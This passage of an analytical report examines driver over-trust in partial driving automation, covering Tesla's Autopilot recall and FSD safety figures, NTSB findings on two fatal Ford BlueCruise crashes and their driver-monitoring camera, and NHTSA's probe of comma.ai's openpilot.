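In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Such a gap amounts to over-trust. NHTSA inferred it from the crashes, its vehicle tests and published research, not from any measurement of what the drivers who crashed had believed. The inference is reasonable, but a bored driver who knew Autopilot's limits could have produced the same data log.

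NHTSA based the comparison mainly on the circumstances of each crash rather than on crash counts. It looked at how long the hazard was visible and what the car and driver did. Teslas report some crashes automatically, while most rival carmakers told the agency that they rely mainly on customers to report them, so a simple count would tend to make Tesla look worse. NHTSA thought the reporting methods did not fully explain the difference in counts.

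### What the recall changed

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as the possibility that, in certain circumstances, the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls may not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla added that it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", and repeated that the driver is the operator of the car and is responsible for its movement. NHTSA later wrote that its own findings aligned with Tesla's conclusion about the defect.

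The remedy was a free software update with five parts. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists each part and the problem it was supposed to address.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that they have cancelled Autosteer | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With it on, cancelling the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
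| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls, such as lights, off the highway |
| Drivers disengage as soon as they switch Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the moments after it starts |
| Drivers stop supervising during the trip | A one-week suspension for repeated lapses |
| Drivers may miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the central screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

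The one-week suspension was the biggest change to the penalties. Until then, a driver who ignored the alerts lost Autosteer only for the rest of the drive. Under the new rules, a driver gets a strike for letting an alert escalate or for triggering frequent warnings, although NHTSA noted that other conditions may apply. Three strikes make a "strikeout", which forces Autopilot off, and three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera, bring the suspension. Read literally, these rules allow a driver to collect nine or fifteen strikes before being suspended.

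Counting frequent warnings was a sensible addition, because a rule that penalized drivers only when alerts escalated would hardly have affected those in the month-long study, who ended nearly all their alerts in the silent phase. The new rule's effect on such drivers depends on how many warnings count as frequent, which NHTSA does not specify in its letter.

Four of the five parts are meant to make drivers pay attention, or at least satisfy the monitor. The fifth, the one-pull setting, helps drivers notice that the car has stopped steering. None teaches drivers which hazards Autopilot can miss. If over-trust caused the "critical safety gap", the recall was aimed mainly at drivers' behaviour and did little to correct their over-trust.

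The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that Autopilot be confined to the roads it was designed for, but the recall did not do this either. Tesla wrote in its filing that Autosteer is intended for controlled-access highways, but its page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, said the remedy would not disable the feature. The stricter checks near traffic controls would probably not have applied at Delray Beach, where the lorry came out of a farm's private driveway.

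### The recall query

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons: crashes in cars that already had the update, preliminary test results, a part of the remedy that owners had to switch on and could easily reverse, and updates Tesla made outside the recall that seemed to address the same problems.

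NHTSA had found 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved loss of grip and five happened after the driver accidentally cancelled Autopilot's steering. The remedy therefore did not prevent every crash of these kinds, but these crashes alone cannot show that it failed, because NHTSA did not yet know how many miles the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on.

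A crude comparison even suggests that crashes fell after the recall. In about a year up to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the three types, or roughly 17 a month. At that rate there would have been about 75 between the recall and the query, almost four times the 20 that NHTSA found. But this is also weak evidence that the remedy worked. Some cars did not have the update yet, reports of recent crashes may still have been arriving, and the winter months differ from a full year. The counts are also small. Even if the mileage were known exactly, 20 crashes would be compatible with a true average of anywhere from 12 to 31, and the nine frontal crashes with a true average of 4 to 17.

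The six crashes on slippery roads are weak evidence about the new attention checks, because no part of the recall dealt specifically with slippery roads, for which Tesla released a separate update. The five crashes involving accidental cancellation test the one-pull setting only if the drivers had it on. It was off by default in cars that received the update after sale, and NHTSA's engineers found that a driver could change it while the car was moving. That leaves nine frontal crashes as evidence about monitoring.

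The test of the warnings was also narrow. Engineers at NHTSA's research centre covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the sequence of warnings began before and after the update. This suggests that Tesla had not made the warnings start sooner when the camera is blocked, which is a serious weakness if drivers can simply cover the lens. But the test did not show how an updated car behaves when the camera has a clear view of the driver, or whether larger text makes people more likely to notice the warnings.

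Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that the recall did little to solve Autopilot's problems and was an attempt to pacify NHTSA. The optional setting and the covered-camera result support his view that Tesla changed little, at least in those two respects. They don't show whether the suspensions and the extra checks affected drivers.

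NHTSA asked Tesla for most of the data that would help answer this. It requested weekly Autopilot mileage for cars with and without the update, and weekly counts of warnings, strikes and suspensions. For each crash, it asked how many hands-on-wheel alerts the driver had received during the trip and how long before impact the last one came. With these figures, it could compare updated cars with those still waiting, over the same weeks and in similar weather. The comparison would be imperfect because Tesla updated cars with a cabin camera and recent hardware first.

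NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each part would prevent, and how it had tested the changes on people. Tesla's answers would show whether it had begun to study its drivers' habits since the Mountain View investigation.

According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), Tesla submitted its first response on 1 July 2024 and asked the agency to keep all of it confidential, so NHTSA has no public version. The agency expected a further response that August.

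NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 updated cars in the first quarterly report, in May 2024, and 2,007,492 by January 2026, which is 98.8% of the recalled cars. The completion rate is very high partly because owners did not have to visit a workshop. It does not show whether drivers with the update watch the road more. It may not show which safeguards a car has now either, because Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the checks that run after Autopilot starts by the time NHTSA wrote its letter in May 2024.

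NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

### Full Self-Driving and the cabin camera

While the query remained open, Tesla owners were moving to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the query does not cover. NHTSA excluded it from the information request. The system makes turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic signals, but it is still partial automation. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission asking European regulators to approve the system, reports that North American owners of cars with the Hardware 4 computer drove nearly two billion miles using the system in 2025, about 4.5 times as many as in 2024.

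Its driver monitoring relies much more on the camera than Autopilot's did in 2020. Tesla says the system uses both the camera and steering torque, and that it issues escalating warnings, tells an unresponsive driver to take over immediately and finally stops the car. In Europe, Tesla has asked for exemptions from Regulation 171 so that the car doesn't have to ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel as long as it can monitor them visually. It has also asked that the car be allowed to start manoeuvres such as lane changes even when it has just warned the driver for being disengaged.

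Tesla supports these requests with data from 513 million lane changes in North America. In the seven seconds before each one, the monitor had issued a warning in only 2.5% of cases and a request for eyes on the road in 0.6%. Tesla says this demonstrates "high driver attentiveness", but it shows only that drivers were satisfying the monitor, including any whose inattention the camera missed.

Tesla's figures on fatigue have the same limitation. On highways, Tesla recorded 67% fewer fatigue events with Full Self-Driving on than when people drove Teslas themselves. Driving with assistance may be less tiring, but drivers choose when to switch the system on, and the comparison counts only the fatigue that Tesla's own software detects.

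The submission also includes a more direct measure of attention. During lane changes in Europe, over 90% of drivers looked at a mirror, a side window or the screen before crossing the line. Tesla concludes that the system "does not induce complacency". But the drivers were in Tesla's engineering vehicles, and the company trains the people who operate its European test fleet. Complacency usually develops in ordinary owners who have stopped expecting anything to go wrong.

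Owners have also found ways to defeat the camera, such as draping a folded banknote over it or wearing sunglasses to hide their eyes, according to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*. Tesla says a car that cannot monitor its driver visually should go back to requesting hands on the wheel. A driver who defeats the camera would then face the torque check, which people had learned to satisfy years earlier. NHTSA found that the recall had made no difference to when warnings began under that condition.

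### The letter about sleeping drivers

On 9 September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary about Tesla drivers who fall asleep. His office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) cites an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them posted that year. He asked whether NHTSA knew of the videos, what data it had gathered on inattention in crashes, and how well Tesla's driver-monitoring camera works when drivers cover it or wear sunglasses or hats. He also asked what findings would lead the agency to treat the monitoring as a defect, and requested answers by 30 September. Tesla, the Department of Transportation and NHTSA did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat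 Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

Forty-three videos cannot show how common sleeping is among people who drive billions of miles, and people share such clips because they are shocking. Some drivers may have been pretending. It is often unclear which system was on, as Carscoops noted of a Model X filmed on a US highway earlier in the year. A short clip also doesn't show what the car did next, and an alarm may have sounded seconds later. Still, sleep is the easiest form of disengagement to define and one of the most dangerous. If even a few of these drivers slept for minutes at a time, the monitoring missed something that should be much easier to detect than daydreaming.

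After a software update in 2025, some Teslas reportedly began giving drivers the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Krishnamoorthi also objected to this message, because it recommends a system that needs constant supervision when the car has detected that the driver is less able to supervise. However, a tired person who is going to keep driving anyway may be safer in a car that holds its lane and checks their eyes than in one that does neither.

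Unlike ordinary attention reminders, the message also implies that the automation can make up for a sleepy driver, which is the belief that driver monitoring is meant to prevent.

NHTSA was already running two investigations of Full Self-Driving. One, opened in October 2025, concerned traffic violations and covered 2.9 million cars. The other, upgraded in March 2026, covered 3.2 million and examined whether the system detects when its cameras can't see well enough and warns the driver in time. Such a warning, like the takeover requests in Nkusi and colleagues' simulator, alerts drivers to a real limit of the car. Neither investigation was mainly about whether drivers pay attention.

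### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's main defence is that its systems prevent crashes overall. If so, some inattention might be acceptable. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it and a US average of one per 702,000 (Tesla North, *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report*, 2025). For Full Self-Driving, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million.

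When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it objected that Tesla does not know about every crash. A car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to report a crash, and Tesla mostly receives data only when an airbag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device fires. In 2021, airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes reported to US police. NHTSA's review found Autopilot crashes that the cars had never reported to Tesla.

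Missing reports matter most for the comparison with the national average. Within Tesla's own fleet, they might affect cars with and without Autopilot about equally, which would leave the ratio between the two roughly unchanged. The larger problem with the comparison within the fleet is that drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, as Electrek points out. Tesla's European submission gives an idea of the difference. When people drove Teslas themselves in North America, automatic emergency braking activated nearly three times as often per mile on local roads as on highways.

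The number of miles between Autopilot crashes also fell for a third consecutive quarter in the 2025 report, according to InsideEVs, while Tesla wrote of "significant advancements" in the technology. The decline doesn't necessarily mean drivers were paying less attention, since the mix of cars, roads and drivers may have changed too.

In June 2026, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Drawing on a Reuters investigation, they wrote that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with national data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder crashes. They also wrote that Tesla had compared its new cars with a much older national fleet, and had counted a crash against the system only if the system had been on in the five seconds before it. Carmakers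 must report crashes to NHTSA if the system was on in the 30 seconds before. The shorter window could leave out a crash in which the driver had taken over from a failing system six seconds earlier. According to Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats*, Reuters found that Tesla had inflated its safety statistics by a factor of three.

Tesla defends its method on its website. It considers the towing data the closest match in severity to the collisions it tracks, but concedes that differences between the data sources may raise or lower the national estimate. It argues that the most valid comparison is between its own cars with and without the system in use, because they share the same reporting equipment.

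That comparison is Tesla's best evidence, and the European submission improves on it by separating types of road. Cars using Full Self-Driving had 69% fewer major collisions per mile on arterial roads, 50% fewer on busier urban streets and 40% fewer on local ones than Teslas driven manually with features such as emergency braking. These advantages are much smaller than the headline numbers, but they would still be large if the system caused them. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose to use the system when conditions are easier. It describes the results as associations, not causal estimates.

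Even a real reduction in crashes would not show that the safeguards work. A car that brakes well for ordinary hazards could lower the total while over-trusting drivers still occasionally hit a lorry that they had ten seconds to see. NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes are therefore consistent with a favourable average. Judging the monitoring would require comparing similar drivers who use the same automation with stricter and looser checks. Tesla is well placed to do this because it changes the checks by software update and records the strikes.

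Outsiders have little data. Carmakers must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles their cars travel, and Markey and Blumenthal wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes from these filings and asked how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records.

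### What Tesla tells its customers

Tesla also uses its safety figures in advertising. On its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the company promises "7x fewer major and minor collisions" and adds that the feature does not replace the driver. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called an earlier version of these claims "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis".

The "7x fewer" figure could mislead customers even if it were exactly right, because it describes a car and a supervising driver working together. In Europe, Tesla itself attributes the low collision rates partly to drivers taking over when necessary and to the monitoring that keeps them engaged. A customer may well take the figure as a measure of how well the car drives alone and conclude that supervision adds little. Markey and Blumenthal warned that misleading statistics can encourage drivers to rely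 on the system too much, although they cited no study of whether Tesla's statistics have done so.

In December 2025, a California judge ruled that Tesla had engaged in deceptive marketing around Autopilot, according to a CNBC report that the senators cite. NHTSA had criticised the Autopilot name when it compared Tesla with other carmakers, but none of the five parts of the recall remedy changed it. Plainer marketing could lower new owners' initial expectations, but it will probably do less for people who have already driven thousands of uneventful miles with Autopilot.

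Seven former Tesla workers who had labelled driving footage for Full Self-Driving said they would not trust it to drive them, according to the Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026). "We have all seen it fail," one said. Their job exposed them to clips of near misses, so they may be too pessimistic, just as an owner who has seen only smooth commutes may be too confident.

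## 2022 to 2026: cabin cameras and the Ford BlueCruise crashes

A cabin camera can check where a driver is looking, which a steering-wheel sensor cannot. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had pointed to General Motors' driver-facing camera as an alternative, and Ford later built one into its Mustang Mach-E SUV to support its hands-free system, BlueCruise. In February and March 2024, two 2022 Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles in separate crashes eight days apart, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

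NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) combines the usual crash evidence with data from the driver-monitoring software. In both cars, the software rated the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash.

### How a camera estimates attention

Driver-facing cameras usually use infrared light so that they can film in the dark. Software finds landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and uses their positions to calculate the head pose, which is the direction the head is facing. To estimate gaze, the software also locates the pupils and works out where the eyes point relative to the head. It then checks which zone the driver's line of sight passes through.

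The Mach-E's camera sits on top of the steering column. Its zones include the windscreen, instrument cluster, centre screen, front side windows and footwells. Any glance toward the windscreen counts as watching the road, and a glance at any other zone counts as inattentive, so a driver who looks out of a side window for too long will get an alert.

The line is approximate. The NTSB gives the camera's maximum error as 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the lower edge of the windscreen. That is accurate enough to distinguish a look at the windscreen from a look at the centre screen. But 200 feet down the road, the same error covers about 14 feet, wider than a highway lane, so the camera cannot distinguish a driver looking at a stopped car from one looking at the empty lane beside it.

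BlueCruise issues its first alert after the driver has looked away from the road continuously for five seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, a message appears there and a chime follows three seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the message and chime come together. After that, the sound becomes continuous, the car adds an alert the driver can feel, and finally it brakes to about 6 mph or a complete stop.

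A single 0.2-second look at the road normally resets the five-second timer. In principle, a driver could alternate 4.8 seconds on a phone with 0.2 seconds on the road, looking away 96% of the time without ever triggering an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel more than 500 feet between looks at the road.

Dark glasses can also hide the pupils from a camera, leaving the software with only the head pose, and people can look down at a phone in their lap while barely moving their heads. Nor can a camera detect that a driver watching the road is thinking about something else, or sees a hazard and expects the car to deal with it, as some drivers did on Volvo's test track.

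Ford did not design this camera to recognise drowsiness or impairment either. A separate feature monitors the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it does not work while BlueCruise is steering, when the driver has the least to do.

### Two crashes

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 pm | 3 March 2024, 3:16 am |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
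| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
| Time the hazard could have been in view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, possibly less |
| Eyes-off-road alerts in the last 30 seconds | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | Centre screen for 4 seconds, windscreen for 1 | Windscreen throughout |
| Software's rating in the last 5 seconds | Attentive, with medium to high confidence | Attentive, with high confidence |
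| Driver's condition | Police found no signs of intoxication | Estimated blood alcohol of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

### San Antonio: alerts, then silence

The San Antonio driver, a 44-year-old man, was driving home to Houston, following directions on the car's centre screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane ahead. Investigators could not establish why, but its driver probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 g/dL, nearly four times the Texas limit. The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver further ahead had seen it in time to change lanes, but the Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

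His car alerted him twice in the last half-minute before the crash. Each alert came after he had looked away from the road continuously for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. Neither alert escalated, so he evidently looked up both times. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The software counted each glance at the road as a return to driving and restarted its timer.

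He responded to the monitor twice and went back to the screen, which is minimal compliance. After that, he looked up often enough to prevent another alert, whether or not he meant to. The NTSB calculates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

Each of his last three looks at the screen was shorter than the two seconds that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens allow, but he looked at the road too briefly between them. On an empty highway at night, the main sign that a vehicle has stopped is that it looks larger as a driver approaches, which is hard to notice in 0.4 seconds. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

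The camera also saved one photograph, two seconds before the impact. In it, the driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open, which could mean that he was falling asleep or looking down. According to the gaze record, he was looking at the centre screen at that moment. The NTSB found no other evidence of fatigue.

One remedy is to add up short looks away from the road over a longer period, as Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, already expects of the best systems. Its protocol limits looks away to a total of ten seconds within any 30 and restarts the count only after the driver has watched the road for two seconds. Such a rule would have stopped this driver from resetting the timer with a brief glance, but it might not have produced another alert before the crash. If he watched the road for two seconds after the second alert, he would have accumulated only about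 four more seconds of looking away by then. Another alert might not have helped anyway, given how he had just responded to the earlier ones. The rule might have helped more earlier in the drive, by making it harder to read the screen for long stretches.

This driver's beliefs about the car are harder to judge. He had bought it new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. Based on that experience and his conversation with Ford, the NTSB concluded that he understood what BlueCruise could and could not do. He told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". If he believed this, he had misjudged his own attention, whether or not he also over-trusted the car.

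But he could not have learned from the owner's manual that above 65 mph, the Mach-E's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking hard for a bridge would endanger the traffic behind. The manual does warn that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system.

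Emergency braking, a separate function, was on and in principle worked at this speed, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to respond to a stationary vehicle at night at highway speed. An owner who had read the manual and felt the car slow for traffic many times could reasonably have expected it to slow for the Honda, so even careful drivers can over-trust the system.

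### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

In the second crash, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Ford driver, a 23-year-old woman, had switched to hands-free mode less than a minute and a half before the crash. The car gave her only one attention alert, 26 seconds before the crash, because she had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. Three seconds later, it recorded that her eyes were back on the road.

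The camera's photograph from two seconds before the impact shows her facing forwards with both eyes open. Her forearms are on the steering wheel, and her left hand is holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the wheel. Phone records show she was not calling or texting, but investigators never obtained the phone, so they could not find out whether she was using an app.

In this case the monitor detected no problem. To find out why, the NTSB put a test driver of similar build in a stationary Mach-E at a Ford site in November 2024. He sat in the position shown in the photograph and looked at various targets while investigators read off the zone the software assigned to his gaze.

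| What the test driver looked at | Zone the software recorded |
|---|---|
| A phone held upright at the top of the wheel | Windscreen |
| A phone held sideways at the top of the wheel | Windscreen |
| The top of the wheel, with no phone | Instruments |
| Markers on the lower part of the windscreen | Windscreen |
| Markers just below the windscreen | Instruments, except in one test where the reading alternated with windscreen |

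The software was good at distinguishing glances at the windscreen from glances at the dashboard. It failed when the driver looked at a phone held above the wheel, because the phone was in the same direction as the windscreen and the software classifies only the direction of gaze, not the distance to what the driver is looking at. The camera could not detect the phone directly either, because it faces the driver from the steering column and has no view of the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

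The test used only one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash. It shows that the error can happen and is repeatable in at least one seating position, but not how often drivers exploit it. The top of the wheel is an obvious place to hold a phone, because the driver can glance past the phone at the traffic. Someone could therefore find this blind spot without trying to deceive the camera.

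### Alcohol or over-trust?

A hospital measured the Philadelphia driver's alcohol level about three and a half hours after the crash. From that measurement, the NTSB estimated that her level was roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08 g/dL when she hit the Elantra. A later blood test found THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, but investigators could not tell how recently she had used it.

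Alcohol slows reactions and impairs judgement, so it alone could explain most of what she did, including the phone, the speed and the failure to brake. She told police that the car had been in "auto drive" mode and that she had been driving no faster than 64 mph, but her actual speed was 72 mph.

The NTSB also blames overreliance on the automation, which it infers from the earlier alert and from the way she seems to have held the phone to avoid another. This evidence is weak. If she did hold it there to avoid alerts, she knew something about how the camera worked and wanted to keep using her phone, but that doesn't show whether she thought the car would stop for a stationary vehicle. The agency writes elsewhere that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash, although it could not interview her or establish how much she had used BlueCruise.

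Her reaction time is uncertain too. At her speed, the curve of the road allowed a view of the Elantra for about five seconds. But a Hyundai Genesis was ahead of her until it swerved around the stopped cars, and the Ford's data do not go back far enough to show when that happened, so she may have had much less time. At the speed limit, the road would have allowed nearly eight seconds, giving both the driver and the emergency braking a better chance.

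The San Antonio crash is therefore the better case for studying over-trust, because alcohol probably does not explain it. The evidence that the driver was sober comes from an officer's roadside check, though, as Texas does not automatically require a blood test after a fatal crash. The Philadelphia crash is more useful for studying the monitor, because the test with the phone did not involve alcohol and the blind spot it revealed would be the same for a sober driver.

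### Would a steering-wheel check have done better?

The Mach-E can monitor torque as well as gaze, so these crashes allow a rough comparison of the two methods. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the car checks both, and the first request to hold the wheel comes after 15 seconds without detectable torque. In hands-free mode, which both drivers were using, it checks only gaze.

In the last 30 seconds of the two drives, the camera system issued three alerts, each after the driver had looked away for five to eight seconds. A torque check would have responded more slowly, and to the drivers' hands, which were less relevant than their gaze. The NTSB believes that the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, although his hands were outside the photograph. A torque check would probably have made him take hold of it, but he could have done that while still looking at the map. Earlier in the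 same drive, BlueCruise had switched to hands-required mode and twice alerted him to put his hands on the wheel, and both times he complied within two seconds.

The Philadelphia driver's forearms were already resting on the wheel, and a torque sensor might have registered their weight as steering. If so, neither that sensor nor the camera would have detected a problem, because the camera would have classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

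The NTSB concludes that monitoring both gaze and torque is better than monitoring torque alone, because a camera directly shows where the driver is looking. The Volvo field study supports this, because a torque sensor would have missed almost all of the distraction in Group C. But detecting more distraction does not necessarily give drivers more accurate beliefs about what is safe. Super Cruise tracks gaze, yet in the survey of regular users, its owners were the most likely to think that texting was safe with the system on.

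### What the NTSB concluded

The board gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation display, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the road as contributing factors. For the Philadelphia crash, it listed first the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and then distraction, probably by the phone, which it attributed to overreliance and misuse. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without the car's speed-limit assistance as contributing factors.

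The report defines overreliance as using an automated system without monitoring it properly, or in situations for which it was not designed. The San Antonio driver clearly met that definition, because he looked at a screen for four seconds out of five at 75 mph while the car steered. But the definition covers only behaviour, so meeting it doesn't show that he over-trusted the car. He may have relied on it out of habit, boredom or a wish to find the next charger, without thinking about what it would do if the lane were blocked.

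On monitoring, the board found that a timer which resets after a brief look at the road does not effectively limit distraction. It also found that the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone in a distracting way without receiving an alert. It recommended that NHTSA require monitoring in all new cars with partial automation that can do at least three things:

- warn drivers about short looks away that add up over time
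- distinguish attention to the road from attention to an object in front of it
- time its alerts to keep drivers' eyes off the road for as little time as possible.

Ford received the same recommendation for its new vehicles. Owners of existing Mach-Es would benefit only if Ford chose to update their cars too, and software alone may not be able to remove the blind spot above the steering wheel. The recommendations replace those the NTSB made in 2020, which asked NHTSA and SAE International to write monitoring standards together. According to the NTSB, SAE showed no interest, and NHTSA now says it has enough expertise to develop standards without SAE.

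The board also asked Ford to prevent drivers from switching off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on, and to restrict how far above the speed limit they can set the system. Even with speed-limit assistance active, drivers can choose a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. The Philadelphia driver had probably not switched the assistance on, since she was going 27 mph over a limit that the car's camera should have been able to read.

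Ford had already limited hands-free BlueCruise to selected highways with no cross-traffic, a restriction the NTSB had urged on other carmakers after the Williston crash. The restriction did not prevent these two crashes because both drivers were on approved roads. Hands-free mode also remained available in the Philadelphia work zone, where the lanes were narrower but still within Ford's limits.

According to the report, monitoring is only one way to keep drivers involved, and designing the automation to need their participation is better than warning them. The report describes steering systems that follow the lane a little less precisely and yield more easily to the driver's hands. Drivers can feel the imperfection, which seems to discourage them from relying on the car too much. This works only if they are holding the wheel, so a hands-free system cannot use it.

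In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described how she limits her own reliance on driver assistance. She drives a Subaru with partial automation and often uses its adaptive cruise control, but avoids the lane-centring. "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted", she told the hearing. She steers for herself mainly because she expects the technology to tempt her into distraction, rather than because she doubts the car. Most buyers, who may have paid extra for the feature, are unlikely to do the same.

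### The updated BlueCruise, and Ford's reply

Both cars were running the original version of BlueCruise, the latest available for them at the time. Shepardson, covering the hearing for Reuters, wrote that Homendy said the investigation had found the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version. CBT News attributes the same conclusion to the whole board, but it is not one of the 20 findings in the final report.

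The statement is plausible. Ford did not expect this generation of sensors to brake for a stationary car in those conditions, and a better monitor might not have changed either driver's behaviour. But it is a judgement about something that did not happen, and it matters which part of the system it refers to. If the updated monitor still resets its timer after a 0.2-second glance, it would have helped the San Antonio driver no more than the original did. If it adds up short glances, it might have alerted him earlier, though nobody can be sure how he would have responded.

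Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to ArcaMax, and promised to give the recommendations serious consideration. It also emphasised the part that alcohol played, though alcohol is relevant to only one of the two Ford drivers. Ford's point about defects is largely fair, since the cameras tracked the drivers' eyes and the timers ran as designed. But it doesn't address the NTSB's objection to the design itself, under which a driver who looked at the road for one second in five counted as attentive.

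Homendy was also sceptical about hands-free driving in general. In *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*, Funk (2026) reports her view that such systems are convenient but do not improve safety, because people come to depend on them and pay more attention to their phones and screens. These two crashes cannot establish that, since they include no comparison with drivers who had to hold the wheel. They do show that when drivers don't have to hold the wheel, the camera is the only check on them.

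At the time of the hearing on 31 March 2026, NHTSA said it had three pending investigations of BlueCruise and would review the recommendations. Thomas Chapman, another NTSB board member, accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance, according to an earlier version of Shepardson's report.

Regulators may also know of only some of the relevant crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. Its cars did not automatically alert the company when an airbag deployed. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, while Tesla, whose cars report many crashes automatically, submitted 2,439. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses many crashes. It also noted that neither its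 investigators nor the police could have confirmed that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help. As a result, nobody can say how often a camera has rated a driver as attentive just before a crash.

### Openpilot

Drivers can also add partial automation to a car they already own. Comma.ai sells devices that run openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26007, on 21 September 2026. The evaluation covers about 30,000 devices from the company's last three generations.

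In all five crashes, a car hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane, as in the two Ford crashes. Two of the five killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. NHTSA has confirmed that openpilot was on in more than one of the crashes, and its early review suggests that the system "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

The agency also quotes comma.ai's advertising, which offers "hands free driving for the car you already have" and software that can drive for hours without intervention. The company's small print tells drivers to stay alert and be ready to take over at all times. As with Autopilot, buyers get two messages, with the more exciting one first. That message may also be accurate, which makes it more persuasive.

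NHTSA says it is concerned with what the software detected on the road. It is not yet known whether the drivers were watching or, if they were not, whether the devices had alerted them. The answers may differ from car to car because owners can replace open-source software with modified versions. In one fatal crash, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped emergency vehicle, and comma.ai told NHTSA that the device appeared to have been running third-party software. A carmaker can send improved driver monitoring to every car, but openpilot users who find the monitoring annoying may be able to install a version with less demanding monitoring.

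## 2022 to 2026: safety ratings, legal requirements and crash records

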